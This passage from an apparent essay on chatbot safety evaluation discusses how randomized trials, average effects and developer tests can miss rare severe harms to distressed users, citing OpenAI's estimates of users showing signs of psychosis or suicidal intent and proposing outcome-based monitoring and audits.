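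The trial leaves some doubt about the effect. In the 14-day group, 86% of participants completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group. The difference between the groups would disappear if dropouts from the one-day group were about 0.4 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed, and dropouts from the 14-day group were as lonely as those who stayed. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they weighted the data to account for dropout, but weighting can only correct for measured characteristics. The trial also admitted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the most dependent users.

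There are few trials like this one. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) notes that little research has estimated the causal effect of chatbots on mental health, and adds that people might lose social skills over the years without feeling lonely in the short term. The existing results also differ between systems. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people who talked to a companion chatbot for three weeks were no more or less lonely than people who played word games. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell faster over a semester among people with access to an app designed to improve wellbeing than in the control group. A developer therefore can't assume that the average effect found in a trial of another chatbot applies to their own.

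### When a few people bear the harm

A slight change in everyone and a drastic change in a few people can produce the same average. Loneliness would rise by 0.10 standard deviations on average if it rose by 0.10 in everyone, or if it rose by 2 in 5% of people and stayed the same in the rest. The second case is much more alarming, but any limit on the average that permits the first also permits the second.

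Heavy users are an obvious concern. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The average participant used it for about 5 minutes a day, and the heaviest user for about 28. People who used it more were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the problems, because participants chose how long to chat, and becoming lonelier may have led some of them to chat more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Even with one, an average dominated by people who chat for about five minutes a day could not show whether the chatbot is safe for heavy users.

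Even rare harms matter when a chatbot has many users. A chatbot that seriously harms 1 user in 100,000 would harm 10,000 people if it had a billion users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of distress in a given week. The last column applies these estimates to the 800 million weekly users that SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at the time.

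| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The figures give a rough idea of how many vulnerable people read ChatGPT's answers, though the groups overlap. They don't measure harm caused by ChatGPT, since many of these people would have been in distress without it.

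A trial that estimates an average could easily miss harm to a group this small. If an update made the 0.07% with signs of psychosis or mania worse by 3 standard deviations and affected nobody else, the average would change by

0.0007 × 3 = 0.002 standard deviations.

The standard error in the eight-week persuasion trial was 0.018, about nine times as large. A random sample of 625 users would include nobody from this group about 65% of the time.

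Even the 0.07% is uncertain, because it depends on a system for detecting distress. OpenAI points out that such a system has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. Suppose the 0.07% is the share of users flagged by a detector that catches 80% of real cases. The true share is then 0.075% if the detector wrongly flags 0.01% of other users, but 0.025% if it wrongly flags 0.05% of them, a difference of about 400,000 people.

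The comparison with medicines also has limits. A doctor can withhold a drug from a patient who is likely to react badly, the packet lists the known risks, and the drug stays chemically the same after approval. Chatbots reach vulnerable people without a prescription, and their developers update them often. The nearest equivalent to a doctor's caution is a system that recognises distress and handles the conversation differently. OpenAI, for example, diverts some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer.

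A drug that improves the average patient's health can still be rejected because it causes too many deaths, and text should meet a similar standard. A bound on the average effect is enough when the harm is mild, reversible and spread over many people, as with a slight shift in opinion. For suicide, psychosis or delayed treatment of a dangerous infection, the developer needs a separate limit on the rate of harm, and better average outcomes for everyone else shouldn't excuse exceeding it.

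### What developers measure

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's published evidence about distressed users would contribute to one, but almost all of it is about what ChatGPT writes. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39 to 52% fewer undesirable ones from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI estimated that the update reduced undesirable responses in real traffic by 65 to 80%. In difficult conversations, between 91% and 97% of the updated model's responses passed automated tests, depending on the topic.

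OpenAI chose hard cases for those collections, so the remaining 3 to 9% doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. The clinicians also agreed only 71 to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable. Since October 2025, OpenAI's standard tests for new models have covered emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies as well as suicide and self-harm. That's an improvement, but like the ratings of health answers, these tests don't measure what happens to the person who reads the response.

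A developer could measure outcomes without withholding a better model from anyone for long. When it releases an update gradually, it can choose at random which users get it first, then ask a random sample from both groups how they are doing. Those who answer would be the labelled sample, and predictions based on everyone's conversations could make the estimate of the update's effect more precise. Users in crisis may be the least likely to answer, so the developer would also need other ways to find out what happened to them.

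The argument from medicines depends on monitoring after release, which appears to be difficult. In another post, OpenAI calls it "a difficult, long-term challenge" to recognise risk that becomes clear only over time, because the signals can be subtle and spread over many messages. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, the company had few reviewers for millions of messages, and they were falling behind on the disturbing ones.

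Reading the most alarming conversations first is the right way to find people who need help, but a small team could also read a random sample of unflagged conversations to estimate how many serious cases the detection system misses. Even if a sample of 3,000 contained no serious cases, the true rate among unflagged conversations could still be about 1 in 1,000. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, that could mean a very large number of missed cases.

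Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could also help with monitoring by sending a chatbot the same prompts at regular intervals and looking for changes in its responses. This could reveal, for instance, that an update had made the chatbot more political, so the developer's old estimates of its effect on readers might no longer apply.
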